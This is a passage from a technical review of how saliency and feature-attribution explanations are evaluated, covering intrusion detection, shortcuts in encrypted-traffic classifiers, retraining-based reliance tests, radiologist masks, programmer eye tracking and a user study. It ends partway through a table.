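El-Mahmoud and colleagues built rule-respecting versions of four explanation methods. Their version of LIME chooses a protocol, draws the other categorical values from training records with that protocol, adds noise to the numerical features and repairs any rule violations before querying the model. They also repair the records used by KernelSHAP. For Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT, they replace the all-zero baseline with a real training record near the decision boundary, but some intermediate queries may still break the rules.

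Changing the baseline, the data that replace missing features, can matter even without any repair. The University of Würzburg's Data Science Chair (2023), in *Our paper "Evaluating feature relevance XAI in network intrusion detection"*, reports that SHAP can give high-quality explanations of intrusion detectors, but only with a carefully chosen baseline. Default settings and common choices that work for one detector may fail for another.

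### What changed when LIME followed the rules

El-Mahmoud and colleagues compared standard and rule-respecting LIME on four intrusion datasets, using a neural network, a random forest and XGBoost, which is also based on decision trees. Each cell lists the results for the three models in that order. Repeatability is how much the sets of top features from repeated runs overlap. Faithfulness here is the correlation between a feature's score and the drop in the model's output when the feature's value is replaced by its average.

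| Dataset | Repeatability, standard | Repeatability, rule-respecting | Faithfulness, standard | Faithfulness, rule-respecting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSL-KDD | 0.17 / 0.23 / 0.15 | 0.52 / 0.74 / 0.62 | −0.05 / 0.18 / 0.14 | 0.20 / 0.66 / 0.38 |
| CIC-IDS-2017 | 0.37 / 0.52 / 0.44 | 0.45 / 0.67 / 0.50 | 0.50 / 0.31 / 0.21 | −0.05 / 0.39 / 0.29 |
| UNSW-NB15 | 1.00 / 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.48 / 0.69 / 0.43 | 0.19 / 0.66 / 0.25 | −0.14 / 0.56 / 0.10 |
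| CSE-CIC-IDS2018 | 1.00 / 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.39 / 0.86 / 0.60 | 0.49 / 0.36 / 0.31 | −0.30 / 0.36 / −0.07 |

Standard LIME had a perfect repeatability score of 1.00 in six of the 12 cases, where the rule-respecting version averaged 0.575. El-Mahmoud and colleagues emphasise this drop, which they interpret as variability that standard LIME had hidden. But in the other six cases, average repeatability rose from 0.31 with standard LIME to 0.58 with the rule-respecting version. The rule-respecting version was about equally repeatable in both groups, so the unusual result is standard LIME's perfect scores. A few features may have dominated every run, or the runs may have shared a random seed. The study does not report the seeds.

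The faithfulness score changed sign in five cases, including all four with the neural network, so its sign depends on how LIME samples its records. Four of the five changes were from positive to negative, which seems to count against the rule-respecting version. However, they do not establish which version is more faithful, because the score is itself computed from records that may break the rules. For example, replacing the longest packet length in an unusually large flow with the average longest packet length can make it smaller than that flow's average packet length.

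In another test, the researchers altered records with FGSM, an attack that shifts a record's features in the direction that most increases the classifier's error. They knew which features had changed, so they could check whether the map ranked those features highest. LIME's top feature was an altered one in 6.4% of cases, compared with 15.2% for the rule-respecting version. The corresponding scores for the top three features were 0.200 and 0.384. Standard SHAP scored zero on both.

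This is a clear relative improvement, but even the better version usually ranked another feature first. FGSM normally shifts nearly every feature by the same amount, so the result also depends on which shifts count as alterations. A feature that changed also may not have affected the prediction.

The study also uses expert lists of six to eight features for attacks in CSE-CIC-IDS2018 and measures what fraction of each list appears in a map's top 15. The score for the best combination of model and method ranged from 0.40 for password guessing against file-transfer servers to 0.63 for password guessing against SSH, a remote login service. These scores are somewhat optimistic because the best combination is chosen separately for each attack. Rule-respecting LIME, the best method at finding altered features, averaged only 0.064 over all attacks when applied to the neural network. A random ranking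 of the roughly 80 features would average about 0.19.

### Different features with the same information

Expert lists are also affected by the redundancy between features that protocol rules make explicit. Suppose an expert lists only "packets per second" for a denial-of-service attack. A detector can calculate the same rate from the number of packets and the duration. If it does, a faithful map highlights those two features and scores zero against the list, even though the detector has found the evidence the expert had in mind.

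Redundancy may also help explain why maps disagree. If two features carry the same information, one method may credit the first and another the second. *Agree to Disagree* compares six explanation methods, including SHAP, LIME and Integrated Gradients, on intrusion detectors and finds that some agree closely while others differ greatly. Methods can also agree for reasons unrelated to correctness. In the audit by El-Mahmoud and colleagues, the rule-respecting versions of Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT had rank correlations above 0.9 on three datasets, but both compared each flow with a baseline record chosen by the same rule.

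Evaluators could accept any set of features that carries the listed information, as some graph benchmarks do with alternative motifs. They could also group features that depend on each other by definition and add up the scores in each group. Grouping also helps with removal tests. Evaluators cannot change the range of packet lengths without changing the longest or shortest length, but they can replace all three values together and keep the record valid.

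One could test whether a detector relies on the features an expert lists for an attack by replacing all of them, and any fields calculated from them, with values from a benign flow that uses the same protocol. If the detector still reports an attack, the remaining features are enough for it to do so, and they may contain a legitimate sign of the attack or a shortcut. The strictest version of this test would edit the packets and recalculate every feature, because a record can obey all the written rules and still describe a flow that no sequence of packets could produce.

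## Network traffic: dataset artefacts and retraining as evidence of reliance

Good encryption makes a packet's payload, the data it carries, look like random bytes, so a classifier should learn little from an encrypted payload except its length. Yet published classifiers that read encrypted packets reach accuracies of up to 98%. Network engineers can name likely sources of this accuracy: addresses, ports, the counters that TCP keeps for each connection, and traces of the recording process. This list is a partial reference answer for checking a saliency map. Unlike deliberately planted cues, these artefacts got into the data by accident, so nobody has a complete list, and researchers still have to find out whether a particular model relies on them.

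An experiment in *NetMamba+* (2026) supports the premise about payloads. Removing packet headers lowered accuracy by 15% to 48% on five public datasets, while removing payloads lowered it on two of them and raised it on three. But the premise has exceptions. Wickramasinghe and colleagues found unencrypted traffic in datasets for testing encrypted-traffic classifiers, and even an encrypted TLS record starts with a few readable bytes that give its type and length. A saliency map that marks payload bytes can be correct in such cases.

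### High scores for a field that never varies

Garcia, Bartlett and colleagues used plain gradients to explain a convolutional network that classifies single packets (*Explaining Deep Learning Models for Per-packet Encrypted Network Traffic Classification*, 2022). The network reads up to 1,500 bytes of a packet as if they were pixels, and the strongest scores fell in the headers. The researchers then retrained the network on only the first 60 bytes of each packet. F1 stayed the same or rose for ten of the 11 types of traffic, and the retrained network was about 22 times as fast.

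The shorter input may still contain up to 20 bytes of payload, although they describe it as free of payload. Its 60 bytes start with the IP header, which normally takes up 20 bytes, and a TCP header can be as short as 20 more. The experiment does show that a network can work without most of the payload. They could have tested whether the original network used the payload by swapping payloads between packets and checking whether its predictions changed.

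One of their maps can be checked against a known answer. The network misclassified an email packet as a file transfer with 99% confidence, and the map gave the IP addresses the highest scores. But the researchers had set the addresses to zero in every packet, so the addresses could not help distinguish one packet from another. The researchers speculate that the network had learned something about the zeros. A simpler explanation is that the gradient measures how the output would change if the zeros became other numbers, which never happens in these data. If reliance means that realistic changes to a field alter the output, the map is wrong to score the addresses highly.

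The first byte also scored highly. In an IPv4 packet, it contains the protocol version and header length, which are the same in nearly every packet, so this score is suspect for the same reason. Garcia and colleagues interpret this byte as the field that signals network congestion, and they worry that the model had learned the conditions on the network where the data came from. But the congestion bits are in the second byte.

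### A decision tree that copies the predictions

*AI/ML for Network Security* (Jacobs, Beltiukov and colleagues, 2022) uses a small decision tree instead of a saliency map. Its tool, Trustee, trains trees to imitate a classifier's predictions, selects the one whose predictions best match the others', and prunes it to the branches that handle most of the data. An expert can then read the remaining rules and look for shortcuts.

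In one case, the classifier was a published convolutional network that takes 784 bytes of a session as input and predicts whether the traffic went through a VPN. Its reported precision and recall were at least 99.9%. Trustee produced a decision tree that uses only bytes 43, 47 and 49 and matched every prediction the network made on the test data.

The reason was a recording artefact. All the ordinary traffic included Ethernet headers, but about 90% of the VPN traffic did not, so the same byte position held different fields in the two classes. In most VPN samples, byte 49 was the protocol number, which is 6 for TCP and 17 for UDP. In ordinary samples, it was part of a hardware address and usually larger than 17.

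Jacobs and colleagues then altered the test data and ran the original network again:

| Altered bytes | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.955 |
| 43, 47 and 49 | 0.955 |
| 32 to 63 | 0.856 |
| 0 to 63 | 0.734 |
| 0 to 127 | 0.398 |

For the second row, they changed the three bytes in the VPN samples to look like those in ordinary samples. The tree would have misclassified every VPN sample after this change, but the network did as well as before. A missing Ethernet header shifts every later field, so many other bytes carried the same information. Although the tree had copied the network's predictions perfectly, it had found the artefact but not the bytes the network needed.

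The last row suggests that the network depended on the start of the sample, since its recall in that test was only slightly above 50%. But random headers are also unlike anything in the training data. Randomising a different 128 bytes, later in the sample, would have shown how much the disturbance itself lowers recall.

Another of their cases avoids this problem by using newly generated attacks. Heartbleed is an attack that tricks a server into sending back part of its memory. A random forest trained on CIC-IDS-2017 recognised it perfectly, and Trustee's tree identified it by the large size of the server's responses. In that dataset, the attacker had also kept the connection open between requests. Jacobs and colleagues generated 1,000 new attacks with similarly large responses but closed the connection each time, and the forest missed all of them. The forest therefore needed more than a large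 response to detect Heartbleed, although the tree did not.

### Counters that identify a connection

TCP gives each connection a random starting sequence number and counts the transmitted bytes from there. Packets from the same connection therefore have similar sequence numbers. If these packets are split between the training and test sets, a classifier can match a test packet to its connection and reuse the label. Zhao, Dettori and colleagues (2025) found in *The Sweet Danger of Sugar* that earlier work on classifying single packets had split the data this way.

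They examined ET-BERT, a transformer trained first on unlabelled packets and then on labelled ones, using traffic from 120 websites. It was 97.4% accurate when packets were split at random between the training and test sets, but only 28.0% accurate when all packets from a connection had to stay in the same set. This gap showed that information was leaking between the sets, but not which packet field was responsible. They therefore returned to the random split and randomised the sequence numbers, acknowledgement numbers and timestamps in the test packets. Accuracy fell from 97.4% to 19.5%.

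That is good evidence that ET-BERT relied on these fields. Sequence numbers normally start at random values, so a random one is still a natural input, unlike a photograph with a grey hole in it. The evidence is less clear for timestamps, because random values may fall outside the range in the training data.

Zhao and colleagues also retrained ET-BERT without the three fields. It reached 52.2%, still well above the 28.0% it reached when connections stayed together, and they conclude that some leakage remained. A random forest was 98.9% accurate with addresses, and address bytes ranked among its most important features. Retrained without addresses, it was still 92.6% accurate, and acknowledgement and sequence numbers were now among the most important features.

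### Searching a dataset for shortcuts

BiasSeeker, from Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Bias in the Shadows*, looks for shortcuts before anyone trains a model. It ranks the packet fields in a dataset by their adjusted mutual information with the label:

$$a_j = \frac{I_j - \bar{I}_j}{\max(H_j, H_{\text{label}}) - \bar{I}_j}$$

Here $I_j$ measures how much field $j$ reveals about the label, $\bar{I}_j$ is its average under random shuffling, and $H_j$ and $H_{\text{label}}$ are the uncertainties about the field and the label. The correction for chance matters because a field with thousands of different values can seem informative by accident.

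An expert then sorts the top fields into three groups: identifiers such as addresses, ports and server names; counters and timestamps whose absolute values identify a session; and fields that depend more on the network than on the application. For the last group, Wang and colleagues compared traffic from the same applications on a fast, stable network and on a slow, unreliable one. The distribution of TCP window sizes, which limit how much data a sender may transmit before waiting for an acknowledgement, differed greatly between the networks, with a divergence of 2.36 compared with 0.06 for the length of the TCP data.

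Wang and colleagues argue that any shortcut must be associated with the label and should therefore appear near the top of the list. This holds for a field that predicts the label by itself. But a ranking of single fields would miss two fields that predict the label only in combination, as in XOR.

To see whether models use the suspected fields, the researchers altered those fields in six datasets and measured the accuracy of a decision tree and NetMamba, a pretrained model that reads raw bytes. They seem to have trained both models on the altered data. Removing addresses and ports lowered both models' accuracy on every dataset. NetMamba's accuracy, for example, fell from 88.5% to 83.1% on ISCX VPN-nonVPN, a widely used dataset of application traffic. The paper also reports a consistent loss from removing server names, but its own figures show slight gains on some datasets.

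Zeroing the sequence and acknowledgement numbers in traffic from one VPN service lowered NetMamba's accuracy from 96.2% to 85.7%, but the tree's only from 96.6% to 95.2%. A ranking of fields computed from the dataset is the same for both models, so it cannot reflect this difference and cannot be the model ground truth for both.

*ShortcutCatcher* (Zhao, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) combines explanations with data from a second setting. It trains a model, uses an explanation method to find the model's five most important features, and retrains without each one in turn. It permanently drops the feature whose removal most improves performance in the second setting, then repeats the process. The final test uses a third dataset that plays no part in the selection.

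The researchers imitated another network by giving the later part of each dataset new IP addresses, shifting its timestamps and recalculating the checksums. A random forest that recognised types of VPN traffic had an F1 of 53.9% in the original setting and 11.4% in the new one. After ShortcutCatcher removed features, its F1 in the new setting was 36.4%. On the 120 websites, F1 fell from 61.4% in the original setting to 9.5% in the new one, and was 20.5% there after the features were removed.

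Such an improvement is also evidence that the original model relied on the removed features, because retraining without them should have made little difference if the forest had ignored them. However, the researchers acknowledge that finding the address and timestamp fields was partly circular, since they had chosen to falsify those fields themselves.

The tool also found an unexpected artefact. In two datasets of Android traffic, the recorded TCP checksums were wrong because the devices' network hardware calculates them after the recording software has copied the packet. All packets in a connection had the same recorded checksum, so it identified the connection. Checksums are for detecting transmission errors and have nothing to do with which application sent the data, so an engineer whose saliency map highlighted them might well have blamed the explanation method.

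### Ports in the ISCX dataset

In *Beyond Measurement Metrics*, Cherepanov, Sessler and colleagues (2026) described each connection in ISCX VPN-nonVPN only by its source port, destination port and protocol. On average, 87% of an application's combinations of these values occurred in no other application. The researchers conclude that a model could do well by learning which ports belong to which application.

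The 87% is weaker evidence than it seems. Devices usually pick one of the two ports from a range of many thousands, so most combinations would be unique even if all applications chose their ports the same way. A unique combination helps a classifier only if its training data included packets from that connection. The ports are therefore a shortcut mainly when packets are divided randomly, as Zhao and colleagues describe, so that packets from the same connection end up in both the training and test sets.

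The experiments with models are more informative. A convolutional network trained without IP addresses was 93.6% accurate. Masking the ports, sequence numbers and acknowledgement numbers in the test data lowered its accuracy to 50.2%. A separate model given only the two ports and the sequence number reached 93.3%, so these fields are enough for high accuracy. The first network probably used them too, although some of its drop in accuracy may have occurred because the masked packets were unlike its training data.

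When Cherepanov and colleagues retrained the network with the same fields masked, it reached 91.1%. It may have learned something meaningful about the applications. But the masking left other fields that can identify a connection, such as timestamps, so the network may also have switched to another shortcut.

### Importance, removal and familiar hosts

In *Shortcut in Generalization*, Yu, Lin and colleagues (2026) compared several ways of measuring a field's importance on the datasets CSTNET-TLS 1.3 (the source of the 120 websites), ISCX VPN-nonVPN, and USTC-TFC (malware and ordinary applications). For this comparison, they converted packet fields to text and used a linear classifier.

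The researchers rank 22 fields in 12 runs, using four ranking methods with three random seeds each. Importance stability is the share of runs in which a field ranks in the top five. The removal effect is how much F1 falls when they delete the field and retrain. Split sensitivity is how much F1 falls, for a classifier trained on that field alone, when the data split must keep each connection whole. The table shows the published results for some of the fields.

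| Dataset and field | Importance stability | Split sensitivity (points) | Removal effect (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSTNET, source address | 91.7% | – | 22.4 |
| CSTNET, destination address | 66.7% | – | −0.4 |
| CSTNET, TCP window size | 50.0% | – | 2.7 |
| ISCX, destination port | – | 48.0 | 0.1 |
| USTC, destination address | – | 29.3 | 0.2 |

On CSTNET, the destination address ranked among the top five fields in eight of 12 runs, yet removing it and retraining did not reduce performance. These results are compatible because two of the four ranking methods score each field separately, so they cannot detect that another field carries the same information, and because none of the rankings came from the classifier that the researchers retrained. The address predicts the website and the classifier can do without it, but neither result shows whether the classifier used the address when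 it was available. The classifier is linear, so its weights could have helped answer that question.

In ISCX, the destination port alone predicts the application far better when packets from the same connection are in both the training and test sets, which confirms the suspicion about ports. Dividing packets at random raised the full classifier's score by 17.8 points when all packets were used, but made almost no difference with only one packet per connection.

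Yu and colleagues also varied how many source addresses the training and test data shared. Going from no shared addresses to complete overlap raised accuracy by 33.3 points for the linear classifier and 32.1 for ET-BERT. When they masked addresses, ports and frame numbers and retrained, the gain was only about 8 points, so most of the original gain depended on those identifiers.

A further test split the data so that no host started connections in both the training and test sets. On ISCX, F1 fell from 72.6% to 23.6% for NetMamba and from 78.3% to 23.2% for YaTC, another pretrained model. These losses show that the models transfer badly to new hosts, but they can't be attributed to addresses alone, because hosts differ in many other ways.

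### What recovery after retraining shows

Yu and colleagues next altered the IP addresses, either by setting them to zero or by giving each connection new ones. They did this either in the test data only or in both the training and test data, which they call matched training. The table combines their results with those of the two other studies that made both comparisons. The first two rows give accuracy and the rest give F1, all in percent.

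| Study and model | Altered fields | Original | Altered in test only | Matched training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues, ET-BERT | Sequence and acknowledgement numbers, timestamps | 97.4 | 19.5 | 52.2 |
| Cherepanov and colleagues, convolutional network | Ports, sequence and acknowledgement numbers | 93.6 | 50.2 | 91.1 |
| Yu and colleagues, ET-BERT on CSTNET | Addresses set to zero | 82.4 | 4.3 | 35.3 |
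| The same | New addresses | 82.4 | 5.4 | 33.0 |
| Yu and colleagues, YaTC on USTC | Addresses set to zero | 99.4 | 88.4 | 99.5 |
| The same | New addresses | 99.4 | 89.0 | 99.4 |
| Yu and colleagues, NetMamba on USTC | Addresses set to zero | 99.4 | 86.4 | 99.4 |
| The same | New addresses | 99.4 | 88.2 | 99.2 |

Zeroing the addresses only in the test data lowered the scores of YaTC and NetMamba by 11 to 13 points, and zeroing them in the training data too recovered almost all of the loss. ET-BERT lost 78.1 points and recovered 31.0, leaving a gap of 47.1 points.

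Let $M$ be the performance score, $f$ the original model, $f'$ the retrained one, and $X$ and $X'$ the original and altered test data. Then

$$\text{test-only drop} = M(f, X) - M(f, X'), \qquad \text{residual gap} = M(f, X) - M(f', X')$$

Unlike the test-only drop, which concerns a single model, the residual gap compares two, and this limits what it can reveal about $f$. If $f$ ignores the addresses, it does equally well on $X'$, so competent retraining should find a model that does nearly as well, leaving almost no gap. A large residual gap is therefore evidence that $f$ used the addresses.

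A small residual gap is not evidence that the classifier didn't rely on the removed feature. In the earlier example, where the server address and the packet sizes each reveal the application, a classifier that relied on the address learns to use the sizes when it is retrained without the address. The residual gap is then zero, as it is for a classifier that used the sizes from the start. Only the test-only drop distinguishes the two. ROAR has the same limitation.

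Yu and colleagues conclude that YaTC and NetMamba lose accuracy when only the test data is altered largely because the training and test data no longer match, and not because information is irrecoverably lost. They are right that the information is recoverable, but the original models may still have lost accuracy because they relied on the addresses, and the retrained models may then have learned to use something else.

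Ordinary-looking new addresses lowered YaTC's score by 10.4 points, compared with 11.0 for zeros, and NetMamba's by 11.2, compared with 13.0. If the main problem were that the models had never seen zeros in those positions, the new addresses should have lowered the scores much less than zeros did. The similar drops suggest that the models relied on the addresses, but do not prove it, because the new addresses may also have been unfamiliar.

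For ET-BERT, the residual gap is clearer evidence of reliance. Yu and colleagues mention that the gap could also arise because zeroed addresses do not suit what the model learned in pretraining on unlabelled packets. An experiment by Zhao and colleagues makes this less likely to explain a gap of 47.1 points. ET-BERT still reached 97.1% when they replaced its pretrained weights with random ones before training it on the websites, so it hardly needed the pretraining. They did not zero the addresses, however, so a direct test would be to train ET-BERT from random weights on the zeroed data.

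In an extreme example of recovery, Jacobs and colleagues repeatedly removed the most prominent features of an intrusion detector that reads 4,480 individual header bits, retraining it until only the TCP options were left. Its F1 fell from 0.999 to 0.990. The dataset evidently contains many substitutes for any one field, so a small loss after removal is almost no evidence of which fields the original detector used.

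Statisticians call removal with retraining "leave one covariate out", or LOCO. Papers differ on what it measures. *LOCO-AdaMP* (2026) says that it measures how important a feature is to the specific trained model. *Interpretable Machine Learning for TabPFN* (2024) more cautiously says that it approximately indicates whether a feature contains information that no other feature has. The example of the two models supports the cautious reading. *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* proves that, for the best possible models under two common measures of error, a nonzero LOCO score implies that the feature is associated with the label even when all the other features are known.

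*All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (2018) instead measures how much one fixed model relies on a feature. Its "model reliance" is the model's expected loss after scrambling the feature, divided by its ordinary expected loss, so a value of 2 means that scrambling doubles the loss. *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (2019) argues against this kind of scrambling because changing one feature independently of the others creates combinations of feature values that the model has never seen.

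*Semi-knockoffs* (2026) describes one remedy, conditional feature importance, which keeps the model and replaces a feature's value with one drawn to fit the other features. But if the packet sizes determine the application and each application has one server, the only address that fits is the original one. The address then gets a score of zero even for a model that uses nothing else, so this method, like retraining, can miss a feature the model relies on.

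Network traffic offers a way around this problem because applications move to new servers. A video call from an address that used to belong to a game is unusual but possible. Researchers could swap server addresses between connections from different applications, correct the checksums, and run the original model without retraining. If its predictions follow the addresses, it relies on them. Ponraj and colleagues made similar swaps between countries, but they swapped bytes selected by an explanation method rather than a known field.

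As a control, the researchers could swap addresses between connections from the same application, if it has several servers. This also creates new combinations of familiar values, but each address still matches the right application. If accuracy falls much more when addresses are swapped between different applications, the model relies on what the address reveals about the application, and a saliency map that gives the address no weight is wrong.

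## Human annotations, eye tracking and user studies

Moving a tumour from one patient's scan to another is harder than moving a server address from one connection to another. Researchers who evaluate image classifiers therefore often ask people to mark what should matter in an image, and use these annotations as the reference.

### Masks drawn on images

*Saliency-Bench* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) collects eight image datasets with a reference region for each explained image. Annotators marked the evidence by hand for two tasks, telling men from women and natural scenes from urban ones. For lung nodules, up to four radiologists annotated each scan, and the benchmark keeps the regions that at least half of them agreed on. A medical student outlined pancreatic tumours, and a radiologist corrected the outlines. In baggage X-rays, the boxes around prohibited items come from security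 inspectors' annotations. For the other three datasets, which cover pets, actions and everyday objects, the benchmark uses the outline of the foreground in place of a human explanation, so annotators did not mark the evidence for the label.

This substitution matters because the right region depends on the question. Elisha, Cohen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rethinking Saliency Maps* that users may want to know why a classifier labels an image as a husky, or why it chooses husky over shih-tzu. The outline of the whole dog is a poor answer to the second question, and the fur may be enough. *Position* (2026) argues that people construct every ground truth through such choices, and recommends building several for the same problem and comparing the results. For the lung scans, one could require all the radiologists to agree instead of half of them and see whether the ranking of explanation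 methods changes.

The table shows some of the results for a ResNet-18 network. Each cell gives the intersection over union with the reference region, the share of hits in the pointing game, and an insertion score. The insertion score is the network's average confidence in the class as the highest-ranked pixels are added step by step to a blank image.

| Method | Men and women | Natural and urban scenes | Everyday objects |
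|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.13 / 0.31 / 0.69 | 0.37 / 0.48 / 0.69 | 0.50 / 0.22 / 0.66 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.34 / 0.21 / 0.36 | 0.54 / 0.28 / 0.51 | 0.52 / 0.33 / 0.72 |
| Occlusion | 0.13 / 0.26 / 0.68 | 0.38 / 0.46 / 0.68 | 0.54 / 0.25 / 0.70 |
| RISE | 0.34 / 0.33 / 0.85 | 0.54 / 0.36 / 0.92 | 0.54 / 0.26 / 0.71 |

On the pictures of men and women, Integrated Gradients and RISE overlap equally well with the annotations, but their insertion scores are 0.36 and 0.85. Grad-CAM overlaps much less than Integrated Gradients, yet its insertion score is nearly twice as high. But the insertion score is not a neutral measure. It comes from the paper that introduced RISE, and it can require the model to classify a blank image with a few scattered pixels, which is unlike anything in the training data.

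The two scores that use the annotations are also hard to reconcile. Grad-CAM's overlap of 0.50 means that, on average, at least half of the area it highlights lies on the object. A pixel picked at random from that area would therefore hit the object at least half the time, yet Grad-CAM's highest point hits it in only 22% of images. The other three methods show the same pattern on this dataset, which may indicate an error in one of the scores.

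On the pancreas data, all six explanation methods that Zhang and colleagues tested on ResNet-18 had overlap scores between 0.06 and 0.12, but these low scores don't necessarily mean that the methods failed. The scans with tumours come from one collection and the normal scans from another, which Zhang and colleagues warn could bias the dataset. A network could learn to recognise the collection, and a faithful map would then need not mark the tumour. Small tumours also make a high overlap difficult to achieve, so the scores alone don't establish why the overlap was low.

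### Does a mask grade the map or the model?

Baniecki, Chrabaszcz and colleagues (2023) argue in *Be Careful When Evaluating Explanations Regarding Ground Truth* that comparing explanations with such masks primarily evaluates the model. They were responding to a benchmark by Saporta and colleagues, who found that saliency maps of chest X-rays matched radiologists' outlines poorly and concluded that doctors cannot rely on the maps.

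To test this, Baniecki and colleagues kept the explanation method fixed and changed the network. They trained a DenseNet-121 to recognise lung conditions, then trained it further with a loss that also pulls its Grad-CAM maps towards the outlines:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{class}} + \alpha\, \frac{1}{n} \sum_{x} \lVert e(x) - m(x) \rVert^2$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_{\text{class}}$ is the ordinary classification loss, $e(x)$ is the map rescaled between 0 and 1, and $m(x)$ is 1 inside the radiologists' outline and 0 elsewhere. A second version swaps the zeros and ones in $m(x)$, which pushes the maps out of the outline. In the table, AUC is the probability that the network gives a higher score to an X-ray with the condition than to one without it. The hit rate is the score from the pointing game.

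| Network | Atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue): AUC / hit rate | Enlarged cardiomediastinum (heart region): AUC / hit rate |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.84 / 0.11 | 0.83 / 0.36 |
| Maps pulled into the outline | 0.84 / 0.58 | 0.87 / 0.93 |
| Maps pushed out of the outline | 0.83 / 0.03 | 0.87 / 0.00 |

The second and third networks are about equally accurate, but Grad-CAM's hit rate on them can be anywhere from 0 to 0.93. Anyone who tested Grad-CAM on only one of these networks would have drawn a conclusion about the method from a result that depends on both the method and the network.

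That conclusion is secure, but it is weaker than the claim that agreement with the mask measures the model's quality. The extra training acts directly on the map. It may have made the network rely on a different part of the X-ray, or it may have changed the gradients that Grad-CAM uses while the network kept relying on the same evidence. In the second case the fault would lie with Grad-CAM, because its maps would have changed when the evidence had not. Other researchers have used similar training to make explanation methods produce misleading results. One could distinguish the two cases by altering the outlined region in each network's input, for example by replacing it with healthy tissue from a similar X-ray, and comparing how far the scores fall.

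The effect was also smaller when Baniecki and colleagues repeated the experiment with three architectures and four other explanation methods. They measured how much more of the saliency fell inside the outline after training towards it than after training away from it. The difference was below 0.1 in 20 of the 23 combinations with a result. It was close to zero for relevance propagation, but they acknowledge that the training for this method worked poorly.

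### What a plausible map is good for

Someone checking a single decision may not mind whether comparison with a mask tests how well the map locates the object or how well it shows what the classifier relied on. Suppose a classifier flags a suitcase and the map marks a knife. The inspector can look at the knife and confirm the alarm without understanding the network or knowing what it relied on. If the map marks an umbrella, the inspector can see that the object is harmless, though it would still be wise to look at the rest of the suitcase.

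For this purpose a human mask is the right reference, and Baniecki and colleagues accept agreement with experts as a goal for a system that combines a model with an explanation. Such agreement does not answer questions about the classifier, such as whether it will still work at another airport with different scanners. A map also does not help when the classifier misses the knife and raises no alarm. Experiments with users can measure how much plausible maps help in practice.

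### Programmers' gaze and model attention

An eye tracker can record where a programmer looks while reading code, and for how long, without any annotation. Using these recordings as evidence of attention assumes that the length of a fixation, a period when the eye rests on one place, reflects the time the mind needs to process what is there. *EyeLayer* (2026) describes this assumption, which goes back to the psychologists Just and Carpenter.

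An early attempt, *Towards Generation of Visual Attention Map for Source Code* (Itoh, Kubo and colleagues, 2019), compared the attention weights of code2vec, a network that predicts a function's name, with the gaze of one novice programmer. In the paper's one detailed example, the weights separated places the programmer looked at from other places with an AUC of 0.85. But both the weights and people's gaze fall on text, so part of this score may only reflect the difference between text and blank space.

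Paltenghi, Pandita and colleagues (2022), in *Follow-up Attention*, gathered much more data, recording 92 sessions in which 25 developers answered questions about code in an ordinary editor. They spent about five minutes on each question. The 45 tasks combined five programs, three questions about each program and three programming languages. One question was whether two threads could end up waiting for each other forever. Three language models answered the same questions. The developers were at least partly correct in almost 70% of cases and the models in 36% to 39%.

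The rank correlation between a model's attention and a developer's gaze was 0.22 for CodeGen and 0.20 for InCoder, both trained on code, and 0.04 for GPT-J, trained mainly on ordinary text. For InCoder, agreement was higher when model and developer were both right than when both were wrong, as one would expect if similar attention reflected similar reasoning. The difference was not significant for the other two models.

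A second comparison concerned the order of reading. From each position in the code, the researchers ranked the lines that a developer was likely to look at next. They compared this ranking with one derived from how attention shifts between successive layers of CodeGen:

| Compared with a developer's next lines | Rank correlation | Overlap of the top three lines |
|---|---|---|
| CodeGen's attention | 0.49 | 47% |
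| Another developer | 0.56 | 42.3% |

CodeGen predicts a developer's behavior better than another developer does on one measure and worse on the other. Much of its agreement with developers is already present in the first layers. Paltenghi and colleagues suggest that the model may need little processing to produce this agreement, perhaps no more than its initial representation of each token. The agreement could then come from visible similarities between lines, such as a shared variable name, without involving the reasoning that leads to the answer.

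Even perfect agreement between developers' gaze and a model's attention would not show reliance, because neither measures it. A developer may stare at a harmless line to rule it out or because it is hard to read, and a model may attend to a token that has no effect on its output. For example, the first-layer attention of the CodeT5+ detectors discussed earlier was equally good at finding vulnerable lines, although the detectors' accuracies differed widely. Testing reliance would require editing a line that both the developers and the model attended to and checking whether the model's answer changes as it should.

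Disagreement between an explanation and human attention is just as ambiguous as agreement. *Do Machines and Humans Focus on Similar Code?* (2024) compared SHAP scores with programmers' gaze for models that summarise code and could not establish a similarity. The paper suggests that SHAP may not be the best way to interpret such models, but SHAP could also have correctly shown that the models rely on different parts of the code than people do.

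Su and McMillan (2026), in *Predicting Human Visual Attention on Words in Source Code*, fine-tune a language model of about 350 million parameters so that its attention to a word matches the word's share of a programmer's total gaze time. The table gives the correlation between predicted and measured shares for people whose data was not used in training, and the correlation of one person with the others in the same study.

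| Task | Participants | Model | One person with the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describing Java code within a project | 10 | 0.45 | 0.38 |
| Describing single Java functions | 10 | 0.48 | 0.53 |
| Finding memory bugs in C | 21 | 0.25 | 0.21 |

The model can outperform a person at this because it learns the common pattern, while each person's gaze also contains individual habits. Its input also includes the words that people fixated, which makes the task easier and closer to predicting how long they looked than where. These numbers don't measure what the model relies on when it writes code. As with the retrained X-ray networks, training can bring a model's attention closer to people's, but this doesn't show that the model now uses the same evidence.

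The bottom row is the most relevant to vulnerability detection. Programmers looking for memory bugs agreed with each other only weakly, so one programmer's gaze would be a poor reference for judging even the plausibility of a detector's explanations. Eye tracking is also imprecise. Paltenghi and colleagues credit each fixation to the lines directly above and below it too, but a security fix may change only one line.

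### Can users predict the classifier?

In *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?*, Kares, Speith and colleagues (2025) asked 168 people to use saliency maps to judge a classifier's performance. The participants (166 in the reported analyses) had degrees in information or communication technology, and about half had never used a saliency map. Each saw maps from only one method (Grad-CAM, guided backpropagation or LIME), all for the same ResNet-50 network. For each of 12 randomly chosen ImageNet classes, participants studied three photographs with their maps, then estimated the network's accuracy on that class and predicted which of six further photographs it would classify correctly.

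The table compares their performance with four of the seven mathematical scores in the study. Deletion and insertion measure how the class probability changes as the highest-ranked pixels are removed or added. Monotonicity also involves inserting pixels, but measures how well the class probability correlates with the pixels' saliency scores.

| Measure | Grad-CAM | Guided backpropagation | LIME |
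|---|---|---|---|
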